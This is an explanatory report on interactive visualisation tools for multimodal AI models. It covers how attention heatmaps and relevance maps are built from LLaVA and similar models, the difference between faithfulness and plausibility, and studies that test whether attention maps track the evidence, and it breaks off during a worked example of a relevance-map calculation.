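# Interactive visualisations for explaining multimodal AI models: what they show, how people read them, and how far they can be trusted

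## How a vision-language model answers, and what explanation interfaces display

A multimodal AI model works with more than one kind of data, such as text, images, sound or video. One widely used type, the vision-language model, takes an image and text and produces text or a score. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and help analyse medical images. Each answer takes billions of arithmetic operations, and a person who read those operations directly would learn almost nothing about why the model gave that answer.

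Researchers have built interactive displays to fill this gap. The most familiar kind scores each region of the image and overlays the scores as a heatmap, with bright colours for the regions that supposedly mattered. Other displays plot the model's internal states as a cloud of points, translate those states into words, or collect the images that most strongly activate one part of the model. In an interactive display, the user can change something and see the display update, for instance by clicking on another word of the answer or by editing the image and asking again.

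### One question about one image

LLaVA-1.5-7B is a convenient example because anyone can download it and several of the displays run on it. LLaVA stands for Large Language and Vision Assistant, and "7B" means roughly seven billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Liu, Li and colleagues built it by connecting the image encoder CLIP to the language model Vicuna through a small network called the projector (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023).

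In *LVLM-Interpret*, Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model a photograph of a man in a yellow shirt and asked, "What color is the man's shirt?" The model answered that the shirt is yellow.

The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into 576 patches (24 rows of 24), each 14 by 14 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers also mix information between patches, so the final vector for a piece of shirt contains some information about its surroundings. The projector then converts each vector to the length that Vicuna uses for words, producing 576 image tokens. (A token is the unit that a language model processes; in text it is a word or part of a word.) *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) gives the input order for LLaVA-1.5 as a fixed opening text, then the image tokens, then the user's question.

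Vicuna passes this sequence through 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, give the same figures, along with the 576 image tokens. At every layer each token has a hidden state, the vector that the layer holds for it. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

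$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^l + F_i^l$$

where $A$ is what the attention heads add and $F$ is what a feed-forward network adds, working on one token at a time. Only the heads move information between tokens. A head compares the current token with itself and all earlier tokens and turns the comparisons into attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If a head gives a shirt patch a weight of 0.3, the vector it takes from that patch enters the head's output multiplied by 0.3.

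After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state of the final token to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. When the text so far is "The man's shirt is", "yellow" has the highest probability. The software appends "yellow" to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

Many displays also use gradients. A gradient measures how fast the probability of "yellow" would rise or fall if a pixel or a number in the model changed slightly. The software computes it by working backwards from the output.

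With 1,024 heads and 576 image tokens, the single word "yellow" has 589,824 attention weights on the image. That is too many to inspect, so every display of attention has to select or average them. Because the image tokens come before the question, they cannot use information from it, and *Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that word-by-word read-outs of their hidden states therefore depend only on the image. A read-out of the shirt patches will be the same whether the user asked about the shirt or something else.

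The grid differs between models. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares InternVL3.5-14B with a larger LLaVA-1.5. InternVL3.5-14B takes images of 448 by 448 pixels and merges each block of four tokens into one, leaving 256 image tokens that each cover a square 28 pixels wide. The losses are larger for video. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) uses a standard setting for Video-LLaVA in which eight frames represent the whole clip, so no heatmap can show what happened between them.

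### Four steps from the model to the reader

Explaining a model with a heatmap involves four steps. Someone takes a quantity from the model, such as attention weights, hidden states or gradients. A method turns that quantity into scores, software draws the scores as a heatmap, and a person concludes something about the model from it. Any step can go wrong even if the other three work.

An attention map can mislead users even when it accurately displays the model's attention weights. Ma and colleagues show the maps of two attention heads for the question "What is the word in the red part?" One head concentrates on the relevant region and the other on unrelated regions. A user who opened only the second map would get a poor idea of how the model found its answer. A large attention weight also doesn't necessarily mean a large influence.

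Averaging over all the heads avoids the choice, but averaging is already a method, and it treats every head as equally important. Yu and Ananiadou use a different one. They take the vector $v$ that a head draws from one position in the input, add it to the hidden state $h$, and record how far the log-probability of the answer word $b$ rises:

$$S = \log p(b \mid h + v) - \log p(b \mid h)$$

Both methods need only one run of the model, but they can still highlight different objects. Gradient methods have the further weakness that a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, while the user usually wants to know what the model would have answered if the shirt had not been there at all.

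LVLM-Interpret then draws its relevance maps (heatmaps that trace an output back through the model's layers) by arranging the patch scores in a grid and enlarging the grid to the size of the image. It enlarges the grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighbouring scores by blending them. A smooth contour along the man's collar comes from this blending, since the method produces only one score per patch. Colour can also mislead. If the software always paints the highest score red, a map in which no region mattered much looks as dramatic as one in which a single region decided the answer.

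In the last step, the viewer interprets the visualisation, and even experts can get this wrong. Yu and Ananiadou discuss an image of two bottles, for which LLaVA wrongly answers that the left one is red. Their map highlights the bottom of the left bottle. They conclude that the model drew on too few of the relevant patches and had not confused left with right. The map is fair evidence that the model did not mix up the bottles, but weaker evidence that it used too few patches, because a correct answer could come with an equally narrow map. Hiding parts of the bottle and asking again would be a better test of the claim about patches.

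### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations can be judged on their faithfulness and plausibility, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

In an example from Yu and Ananiadou, a model is asked "What is the color of the dog?" about an image containing a dog and a pillow. Attention averaged over all heads is higher on the pillow than on the dog, while their log-probability method highlights the dog. Yu and Ananiadou count this in favour of their method, and most viewers would probably agree at a glance. But that judgement would rest only on plausibility, because a person asked about a dog looks at the dog. A model can take a colour from the wrong object, and if this one did, the pillow map would be more accurate and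 the dog map would be plausible but wrong.

Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that does not depend on where a viewer expects the model to look. Yu and Ananiadou asked a model about colours in a set of animal photographs, took the 20 highest-scoring positions, and translated what the heads draw from them into vocabulary words. The correct colour ranked near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.719 (1 would mean first place every time), against 0.017 for a random colour. This result is partly circular, because the method picks positions that raise the probability of the answer word. In a more independent check, they named a different animal in the question, and the total attention on those positions fell from 0.807 to 0.564, so the model's use of these patches does depend on what the user asks. Neither result settles the pillow case. Covering the dog, then the pillow, and comparing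 the answers would come much closer.

Explanations in words have the same problem. A vision-language model will write a paragraph about why it answered "yellow", but Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) point out in *ExCritique* that an explanation can agree with the model's answer without reflecting the process that led to it.

### The interfaces

The early displays served specialised models. *M2Lens* (2021) covers models that judge sentiment from language, sound and visual cues. Aflalo, Liu and colleagues (2022) believed their *VL-InterpreT* was the first interactive tool for multimodal transformers, the family of attention-based networks to which LLaVA belongs. It saves the attention weights and hidden states for a set of examples, 100 in their demonstration, for the user to browse. LVLM-Interpret, built by several of the same people, runs the model live, and the user can type a new question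 or repaint part of the image. This lets users test a guess, which they can't do with stored examples.

*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) covers the widest range of data, including audio, video and time series. Its display takes the user through four questions: how much each modality contributes, which parts of one modality interact with which parts of another, what the model's internal features respond to, and how those features combine into a prediction.

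Interfaces from 2025 and 2026 display several kinds of explanation. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) comes with an application that draws heatmaps over charts while a model interprets them. *LatentLens* (2026) has a demo that describes image tokens in whole words and phrases at every layer. ExCritique helps people sift through thousands of explanations written by a model, without examining the model's internals.

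Displays for image and video generators have a different task because the output is a picture. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, and at each step attention links the words of the prompt to places in the emerging image. Displays commonly add up this attention into one final heatmap per word. According to *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), such maps hide how attention reorganises along the way, and its display shows the steps separately. *Attention of a Kiss* (2025) does something similar for video and is designed for artists. *AttentionBender* (2026) deliberately distorts the attention and places the resulting videos beside an undistorted one, which shows how attention affects the output as well as where it falls.

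| Interface | Year | Models covered | What it shows | What the user can change | Tests with people, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M2Lens* | 2021 | Sentiment models (language, sound, visual cues) | Influence within and between modalities; frequent feature sets | Group of features to explore | Expert interviews |
| VL-InterpreT, by Aflalo and colleagues | 2022 | KD-VLP, an image-and-text model | Attention heatmaps, statistics per head, plots of hidden states | Stored example, layer, head, word or patch | None; case studies |
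| MultiViz, by Liang and colleagues | 2022 | Eight models; text, image, audio, video, time series, tables | Importance of inputs, interactions, feature galleries, prediction weights | Dataset, model, feature | Yes; three people per condition in one study |
| LVLM-Interpret, by Stan and colleagues | 2024 | LLaVA and similar models | Attention heatmaps, relevance maps, causal graphs | Image, question, layer, head, word or patch | None; case study |
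| LLaVA tool, by Yu and Ananiadou | 2024 | LLaVA | Two heatmaps and the ten most important heads | Image and question | None |
| *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* | 2025 | Several models that read charts | Attention-guided heatmaps | Model, layers, settings, image | – |
| *Attention of a Kiss* | 2025 | A video generator | Attention maps for each word of the prompt | Step, layer, head | – |
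| *AttentionBender* | 2026 | Video generators | Videos with altered attention beside a baseline | Filters on the results to compare | – |
| *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* | 2026 | Text-to-image generators | Heatmaps per word and denoising step | Denoising step to inspect | – |
| ExCritique, by Hossain and colleagues | 2026 | Models that answer multiple-choice questions about images | Quality scores for written explanations, with the evidence behind them | Score filters, single items, models to compare | Yes; 16 AI researchers and practitioners |

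The case studies in the last column call for some caution. When the makers of a tool choose an example and interpret the display themselves, they show that the tool can produce a sensible explanation, but not that other people would read the display correctly. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review, credits interfaces of this kind with turning model internals into "intuitive and interactive experiences". An intuitive display makes an explanation seem plausible, but the explanation may still not be faithful to the model.

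VLM-Lens is not in the table because it collects data for other software to display or analyse. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, built it to extract internal states from 16 base models and more than 30 variants and store them in a database. They argue that earlier tools for vision-language models, including LVLM-Interpret, each support only one model. Stan and colleagues claim that LVLM-Interpret applies to any vision-language model built on a transformer language model. Both could be right if Stan and colleagues mean that the tool could support other such models once someone writes the necessary code.

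### Who looks at the displays

A researcher usually wants to know how the model works in general, for example which attention heads carry colour information. A developer has seen a wrong answer and wants to find its cause, preferably one that suggests a fix. A domain expert such as a radiologist knows the subject better than the model does, and wants to know whether it relied on the evidence a competent colleague would use. An auditor examines a system on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the public, and needs to know whether the maker's claims hold across many cases. A person affected by a decision wants to know why it went against them and what would have changed it.

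A single heatmap is much more useful to some of these people than to others. The map of one attention head at one layer may be what a researcher needs, but it is close to useless to someone whose insurance claim was rejected. An auditor doesn't learn much from one image either. Even specialists struggle with the number of examples. One of the nine AI researchers and practitioners whom Hossain and colleagues interviewed said that in practice "we do not inspect every example", and called sampling "not very satisfactory".

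*AnimatedLLM* (2026) finds that most visualisation tools for language models are made for researchers or other knowledgeable users, while lay people turn to blog posts and videos. Some recent tools are aimed at non-experts, including *PatchLens* (2026) and ELIA, presented in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), but both deal with text models. ELIA uses a vision-language model to describe its charts in plain language. These descriptions probably make the charts easier to approach, but they also put a second model between the reader and the model being explained, and the second model's text can also be plausible but wrong.

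### What outsiders can reach

Recording attention weights, hidden states and gradients as a model runs requires access to the model's weights and control over the software that runs it. This is why VLM-Lens supports only open-source models and PatchLens works on open-weight ones. The makers of closed models do not release the weights, so outsiders can study only the images and questions they send in and the text they get back.

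Inputs and outputs can still reveal a good deal. Stan and colleagues showed LLaVA the same picture of a garbage truck twice and varied the wording of the question. The model answered once that yes, the door was open, and once that yes, the door was closed. They used relevance maps to argue that the model had relied more on the text than on the image, but the contradiction can be seen without access to the model's internals. So can the result of recolouring a yellow shirt purple or green. The answer changed to match, which is good evidence that the model took the colour from the image. ExCritique can score a written explanation from the image, the question, the answer options and the explanation. *VisMoDAl* (2025) compares a model's performance on clean and corrupted images, which an outsider can also do.

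Mapping which patches an answer depends on takes more computation without access to the model's weights. An outsider can hide the patches one at a time, which on LLaVA's grid takes 577 runs, one for each patch and one for the intact image. Yu and Ananiadou, who use the weights, get their map from one run in under two seconds on a single graphics processor. An outsider can reduce the number of runs by hiding larger blocks, but this makes the map coarser.

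Much of what researchers know about internal displays therefore comes from open models, often LLaVA, whose 1.5 version dates from 2023. Only a closed model's maker, or someone the maker gives access to, can check whether the displays behave the same way in that model.

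## Attention heatmaps

An attention heatmap colours each patch of an image according to the attention weight it receives from a token, either at one head or averaged over several. The model already computes these weights while it answers, so the software only has to save and draw them, and people are tempted to treat the heatmap as a record of what the model "looked at".

### Building a heatmap for one word

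At each head, the model multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights, and values are what the head passes on. For a token with query $q$, the weight on token $j$ is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. In LLaVA the sum runs over the token itself and everything before it. A larger dot product between query and key gives a larger weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B a hidden state has 4,096 entries, and each head works with vectors of 128.

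In the yellow-shirt example, a user might want a heatmap for "yellow" in the answer "The man's shirt is yellow". The model predicts "yellow" at the previous token, "is", so the attention weights that helped produce it are those computed at "is". The weights computed at "yellow" help predict the next token. The two heatmaps can differ, so a display that lets users click on an answer word should indicate which one it shows.

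The user then picks a layer and a head, which leaves one weight for every token so far. The software extracts the 576 image weights and arranges them in the 24 by 24 grid. Counting from zero, patch $i$ goes into row $\lfloor i/24 \rfloor$ and column $i \bmod 24$. Patch 300 goes into row 12, column 12, and covers pixels 168 to 181 in both directions. If the software misplaces the start of the image tokens by one position, almost the whole map moves 14 pixels sideways, which few people would notice on a large shirt.

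Many programs rescale the image weights to add up to 1 before colouring the grid. Suppose an opening text token has a score of 6, a shirt patch 4 and a wall patch 2, which gives weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. After rescaling, the shirt patch has 0.88 of the image's total, so the map seems to show a strong focus on the shirt, even though the head took most of its input from the text token. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that image tokens in a real model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, also get less attention per token than text tokens throughout the model, although their relative share rises in the deeper layers. Printing the total image weight next to the map could avoid this confusion.

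### Which token draws on which

The attention weights of one head form a square table, with a row for each token that draws information and a column for each token it can draw from. VL-InterpreT divides this table into four blocks. The text-to-text block shows attention between words, the image-to-image block shows attention between image patches, and the two cross blocks show attention between words and patches, one for each direction.

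In a case study with the KD-VLP model, Aflalo and colleagues selected the word "plants" at layer 11, head 8, and the heatmap covered the plants in a garden scene. When they selected the token for a little girl, it covered the girl. These maps have two possible readings, even though they look easy to interpret. The model may have used those image patches to update its representation of the word, or used the word to update its representation of the patches.

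The paper supports both readings. It gives the "language-to-vision" block one row per word and one column per patch, and describes it as the text tokens' dependency on the visual tokens. But it then explains that the query comes from the selected image patch and the keys from the text, which would mean the patch draws on the words. The description of the "vision-to-language" block has the same mismatch in reverse. Later passages refer to attention "to" a word and, in another example, "from" the columns of a building, but these prepositions don't show which way the information moved.

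A row of the attention matrix adds up to 1, so it shows how one token divided its attention. A column has no fixed total, so a patch can have a bright column just because many tokens each gave it a little weight. In LLaVA, attention between text and image runs almost entirely one way, because image tokens can't draw on the question. KD-VLP uses both directions. The label "text-to-image attention" is ambiguous, and labels such as "patches this word drew on" and "words that drew on this patch" would make the direction clear.

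Text-to-image generators usually compute cross-attention in the other direction. The queries come from places in the emerging picture, and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. At each place, the weights across the words add up to 1. A heatmap for "dog" shows the weight on "dog" at every place, so it shows where the model drew on that word relative to the rest of the prompt. Adding a word can change the map even if the dog stays where it was. The text encoder also mixes the words before the image model uses them. In "a brown dog", the vector for "dog" may already contain information from "brown", so a faint map for "brown" would be poor evidence that the colour had no effect on the picture.

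### Why a large weight can have little effect

A patch's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. A patch with weight 0.4 and a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.2. A patch with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 6 contributes one of length 0.6, three times as long, but it would look four times fainter on the heatmap. The direction of the vector matters too, since a contribution can make "yellow" less likely. Yu and Ananiadou's log-probability score reflects both length and direction, which a plain attention map leaves out.

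The head is also only one of several routes to the answer. Information from earlier layers can bypass the head on display, and the feed-forward networks add their own part. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tracked layer by layer how far the correct word leads its closest competitor. At the layer where the image made the most difference, feed-forward networks accounted for between 47.6% of the update (in PaliGemma) and 82.1% (in LLaVA-1.5). Attention still matters, because a feed-forward network can only work with what the heads have already brought to that token, but a lot of processing happens after the step that the heatmap displays.

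Information also moves before it reaches the token the user selected. A patch on the man's sleeve may already hold information about his trousers when it leaves the encoder. The words of the question can then take information from the image in an early layer, and "is" can take it from those words in a later one. The heatmap for "is" may then be almost blank even though the answer depends on the shirt.

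Some image tokens consistently get large attention weights even when they have nothing to do with the text. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call these tokens visual attention sinks and trace them to extreme values in a few entries of their hidden states. Removing the tokens left the models' performance unchanged. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found a related effect in image encoders. Some uninformative background patches had unusually large vectors, which the network apparently used to store information about the whole image. When they gave the network a few extra tokens for this purpose, called registers, the odd patches disappeared from the attention maps.

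Liu and colleagues also saw isolated bright patches far from any evidence, but they attribute them to textures and edges that resemble the relevant region. If a patch's score is more than ten times the highest score among its neighbours, their software replaces it with the neighbours' average. They use the cleaned map to highlight parts of the image for the model, and leaving out the cleaning step reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 73.4% to 70.9%. Although the filter helps the model, it has a drawback in a display for people, because viewers cannot tell from the tidy map that some of the model's largest weights are missing.

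### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions in work on text-only models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that used one attention layer to weight the words of a text. They found that the weights mostly agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out a word. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible heatmaps go with the same answer, it's hard to present either as the reason for it.

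Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example after training, whereas a network computes its weights from every input using the same parameters. They argued that an alternative set of weights should count only if some trained network would produce it. They trained networks to produce such alternatives and found them harder to obtain this way. On some of the datasets, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, so those datasets can't settle the question. They also argued that a second possible explanation refutes the first only if an explanation must be unique.

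Neither paper settles the matter for vision-language models, because the networks they studied had one attention layer close to the output, while LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads across 32 layers. But the exchange showed that people were using attention to answer several questions at once. For a heatmap over an image, it helps to separate three questions: where the head drew information from, whether the answer depended on that information, and whether the answer is right.

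In one of VL-InterpreT's case studies, a user asks about the colour of someone's attire, a maroon dress. KD-VLP answers "white", and the heatmap highlights some white feathers. The map shows where the selected head drew information from. Aflalo and colleagues conclude that the model misidentified the attire and answered with the colour of the feathers. That is plausible, but repainting the feathers green and asking again would test it. The map also doesn't show whether the answer is right. A viewer who didn't know what the question referred to would find a patch of colour on the feathers just as reassuring as one on the dress.

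### Does a tidy map mean a correct answer?

Mann and colleagues tested the belief that focused attention signals a trustworthy answer. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same experiments and main results, so this report counts the two papers as one study. The models were LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The main analysis covers 3,090 samples: 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, 2,000 on counting and spatial relations, and 90 open-ended ones.

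For each layer, they averaged the weights over all heads and all words of the answer and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then measured how spread out the resulting map was, using its entropy,

$$H = -\sum_s m_s \log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the share of patch $s$. Entropy is low when a few patches hold most of the weight. They also kept only the top 30% of the attention mass and counted how many separate regions remained beyond the first. If tidy maps went with correct answers, both numbers should be lower when the model is right.

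They found no such relationship. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of regions (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy. These correlations pool three models, which could hide a relationship within one of them, but on the yes/no questions the measures predicted correctness no better than chance for each model separately. A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention was 52% to 55% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing.

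Attention weights contain some information about correctness, but not in a form that someone could read from a heatmap. A classifier that used the weights from all 32 layers reached an AUROC of 0.725, while one trained on a single hidden state reached 0.956. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

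A focused attention map can accompany a wrong answer. When asked "Is the dog wearing a collar?", PaliGemma concentrated its attention in a single region and answered no, although the dog was wearing one.

In a separate experiment, Mann and colleagues hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA and 11.3 on PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting information from the image, even though its shape doesn't predict whether the answer will be right. The conclusion is reasonable, but the masking result is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because hiding any 30% of the patches (about 173 on LLaVA's grid) would probably lower accuracy somewhat. Their main results don't include a test that hides the same number of patches at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from hiding the high-attention patches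 in particular.

The correlation is more solid, but it supports a narrower claim than the papers' titles suggest. Entropy and the number of regions describe a map's shape but not where its attention falls, so a map concentrated on the wrong object scores as well as one concentrated on the right object. Averaging over all heads could also hide a few informative ones. However, when Mann and colleagues restricted the analysis to the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, attention features explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness.

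The study tested whether the tidiness of a heatmap correlates with the correctness of the answer, which is different from testing whether the heatmap is faithful. A faithful heatmap shows what caused an answer even when the answer is wrong, so the correlation could still be zero if every heatmap were perfectly faithful. The study is therefore a good reason not to use tidiness as a confidence score, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer can use a heatmap to find the source of an error.

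The models are small, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024. Mann and colleagues expect that larger models might behave differently. The two papers also differ on some secondary figures. For example, accuracy after bypassing one feed-forward network in Qwen2-VL is 60% in one paper and 65% in the other. The correlations and the masking losses are the same in both.

### Evidence that attention finds the right region

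Liu and colleagues examined where attention falls, which Mann and colleagues left out. They used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the part of the image that contains the answer, and compared the attention inside and outside the boxes. In the deeper layers, patches inside the boxes got much more attention even when the model answered wrongly, which the researchers call "seeing but not believing".

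This is one explanation for the near-zero correlation. If attention lands on the evidence whether the answer is right or wrong, readers can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The two studies' findings on LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to conflict, but both can be true. Mann and colleagues report that the model's attention sharpens abruptly at layer 2 and then hardly changes for about 28 layers. Liu and colleagues report that shallow layers put little attention on the image and deeper layers pick out the evidence. A map can move from one object to another without becoming sharper, and rescaling each map hides changes in the total weight on the image.

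The choice of layers strongly affects how well attention matches the boxes. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the percentage chance that a random patch inside the boxes gets more attention than a random patch outside. For the last column, Liu and colleagues selected the best tenth of the layers for each model, which they say takes about 100 annotated examples.

| Model | All layers | First half | Second half | Selected layers |
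|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.9 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 76.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.5 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 57.0 | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.8 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

For Qwen2.5-VL 32B, the average over all layers is not far above chance, but the selected layers do quite well. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the model's attention is largely unrelated to the evidence.

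Agreement with boxes drawn by people tests only plausibility. To find out whether the attended regions matter to the model, Liu and colleagues darkened the parts of the image that received little attention and asked the question again. The share of exact answers rose from 73.4% to 78.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and from 69.3% to 75.8% for the 32B version. So the highly attended regions contained useful evidence that the models had not fully used. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had the largest gain, 11.1 points, but this is weaker evidence about its own attention because a memory problem led Liu and colleagues to highlight its images using the attention of Qwen2.5-VL.

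The models also may not have "seen" the evidence in any strong sense. The questions in these tests are about receipts, documents, infographics and text in photographs. An encoder may capture that there is writing in a certain place without capturing what it says, in which case attention would land on the right patches but the text would not be legible from them. This could easily explain some of the errors. The gains from darkening the background suggest that it doesn't explain all of them, since darkening adds no detail to the text.

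### Heads that localise objects

Even if most heads have uninformative maps, a few good ones could be enough to locate the objects that a text refers to. Kang and colleagues, who described the visual attention sinks, argued this in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding* (2025). They looked for heads whose attention is concentrated in space and used them to locate the objects. Park, Choi and colleagues point out in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) that Kang and colleagues didn't test whether the model needs these heads.

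Park and colleagues did test this. They asked models to draw a box around an object described in words, and scored each head by the total attention weight from the model's output tokens to the image patches inside the correct box, averaged over examples. Switching off the 20 highest-scoring heads, which make up 1.7% to 2.6% of all heads in the four models they studied most closely, reduced accuracy at drawing boxes by up to 80 percentage points. Switching off 20 random heads had little effect. The pattern was the same in all eleven models.

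The selected heads matter for other tasks as well. On Spatial457, a set of questions about spatial relations, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.2% with all its heads, 76.4% without 20 random heads and 36.9% without the selected ones. After losing these heads, the models still wrote fluently and in the right format, but when drawing boxes they mostly gave valid coordinates for the wrong place. One model had correctly called a bike purple before, but now replied to a question about its colour that the bike wasn't clearly visible.

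Which heads these are probably depends more on the language model than on the vision-language model built on it. Magma-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B share a language model but have different image encoders. Park and colleagues took the heads they had identified in each model and switched off the same heads in the other. Magma's accuracy dropped from 68.8% to zero and LLaVA-NeXT's from 85.8% to 5.8%.

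This is much stronger evidence than a set of convincing maps, and it suggests that a display should start with heads like these instead of an average. Five to ten annotated examples were enough to find nearly the same heads as 200. Switching off the heads that Kang and colleagues' method selects for their concentrated attention did considerably less damage than switching off these. So the heads with the neatest maps aren't necessarily the ones the model relies on most, and a user who browses heads and stops at a neat map may well pick the wrong one.

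Switching off a head also removes everything it carries, including what it draws from the text. So the experiment establishes that the head matters, but not that each bright patch on its map does. Park and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights mainly capture where the head takes information from, and less what that information is.

### Attention trained to point at the evidence

Developers can also train attention to be a better guide. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a small network called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The model writes what to check in the image, and 32 trained query vectors in the grounder then gather information from the image patches. During training, the system gets a reward for a correct answer, and only then can it get a bonus if the grounder's attention resembles a relevance map from another model.

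Zhu and colleagues then ran the kind of deletion test that the masking experiment above lacked. The system scored 83.8% on V\* Bench, which tests fine visual detail and the relative positions of objects. Hiding randomly chosen regions lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. Hiding the same number of regions chosen by the grounder's attention lowered it by 47.3 points, to 36.5%.

The gap is large enough to show that the answers depend on what is in those regions, but it doesn't quite show that the information reached the answers through the grounder's attention. The underlying model also has access to the image, and if a question is about one small object, covering that object will ruin the answer regardless of what located it. A good object detector might have done as well on this test. The result also applies only to one added component that training rewarded for attending to the right regions,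 and there's no reason to expect the same of an ordinary attention head in LLaVA.

*CAMAL* (2026) provides further evidence that training helps. It uses segmentation masks, which mark the exact outline of an object, to teach a model where to attend. One test removes pixels in order of attention and measures how the model's confidence falls, and a second inserts pixels in the same order and measures how it rises. Attention trained with the masks did better on both tests than attention without them.

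These results differ so much that a general verdict on whether attention is faithful would be misleading. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in the title of their paper, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, which is cited by *AnswerMap* (2026), a paper that derives its own maps from answer probabilities. Faithfulness varies between models and between attention heads, and it can also vary from one question to the next.

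*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a task in which models compare two nearly identical pictures. In one, the attention map shows almost nothing where the pictures differ, and the model appears to guess. In another, the map highlights the difference, but the text describes it wrongly. Lv and colleagues also found that attention to the image decreases steadily as a model writes out its reasoning. A heatmap for a word near the end of a long explanation may therefore represent very little attention to the image, but rescaling would make it look as strong as a map from the beginning.

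A tool's makers would need to run deletion tests on the model and type of question their users care about, because good results on others may not carry over. For instance, every vision-language model that *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested on chest X-rays failed at least one of three heatmap tests.

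## Maps of the image regions an answer depends on

An attention heatmap shows where a head took information from at one step. Researchers find out which parts of an image an answer depends on by either tracing the influence of each patch through all the layers or changing the image and seeing what happens to the answer. Both methods produce a heatmap, and a viewer usually can't tell from the colours which one was used.

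### Relevance maps

LVLM-Interpret draws its relevance maps with a rule from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. At each head, the software takes the table of attention weights $A$ and the gradient $\nabla A$ of the answer word's score with respect to each weight. It multiplies the two tables entry by entry, replaces negative results with zero and averages over the heads:

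$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_h\big((\nabla A \odot A)^+\big)$$

The gradient for an attention weight depends on the value vector that the weight multiplies, so the result reflects the value vectors, which plain attention maps leave out.

A second table, $R$, holds the relevance of every token to every other token. It starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer each token contains only its own information. In a model like LLaVA, where text and image go through the same attention layers, each layer then updates it by

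$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

Take three tokens: a shirt patch, the word "shirt" in the question, and "is", where the model predicts "yellow". In layer 1 the word draws on the patch through two heads. One has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 1.6, which gives 0.8. The other has a weight of 0.9 and a gradient of −0.3, which gives −0.27 and therefore counts as zero. The average is 0.4. In layer 2, the same calculation gives 0.5 for "is" drawing on the word and 0.05 for "is" drawing directly on the patch. With every other entry of $\bar A$ at zero, the two updates are

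$$R_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2 = R_1 + \bar A_2 R_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&1&0\\0.25&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

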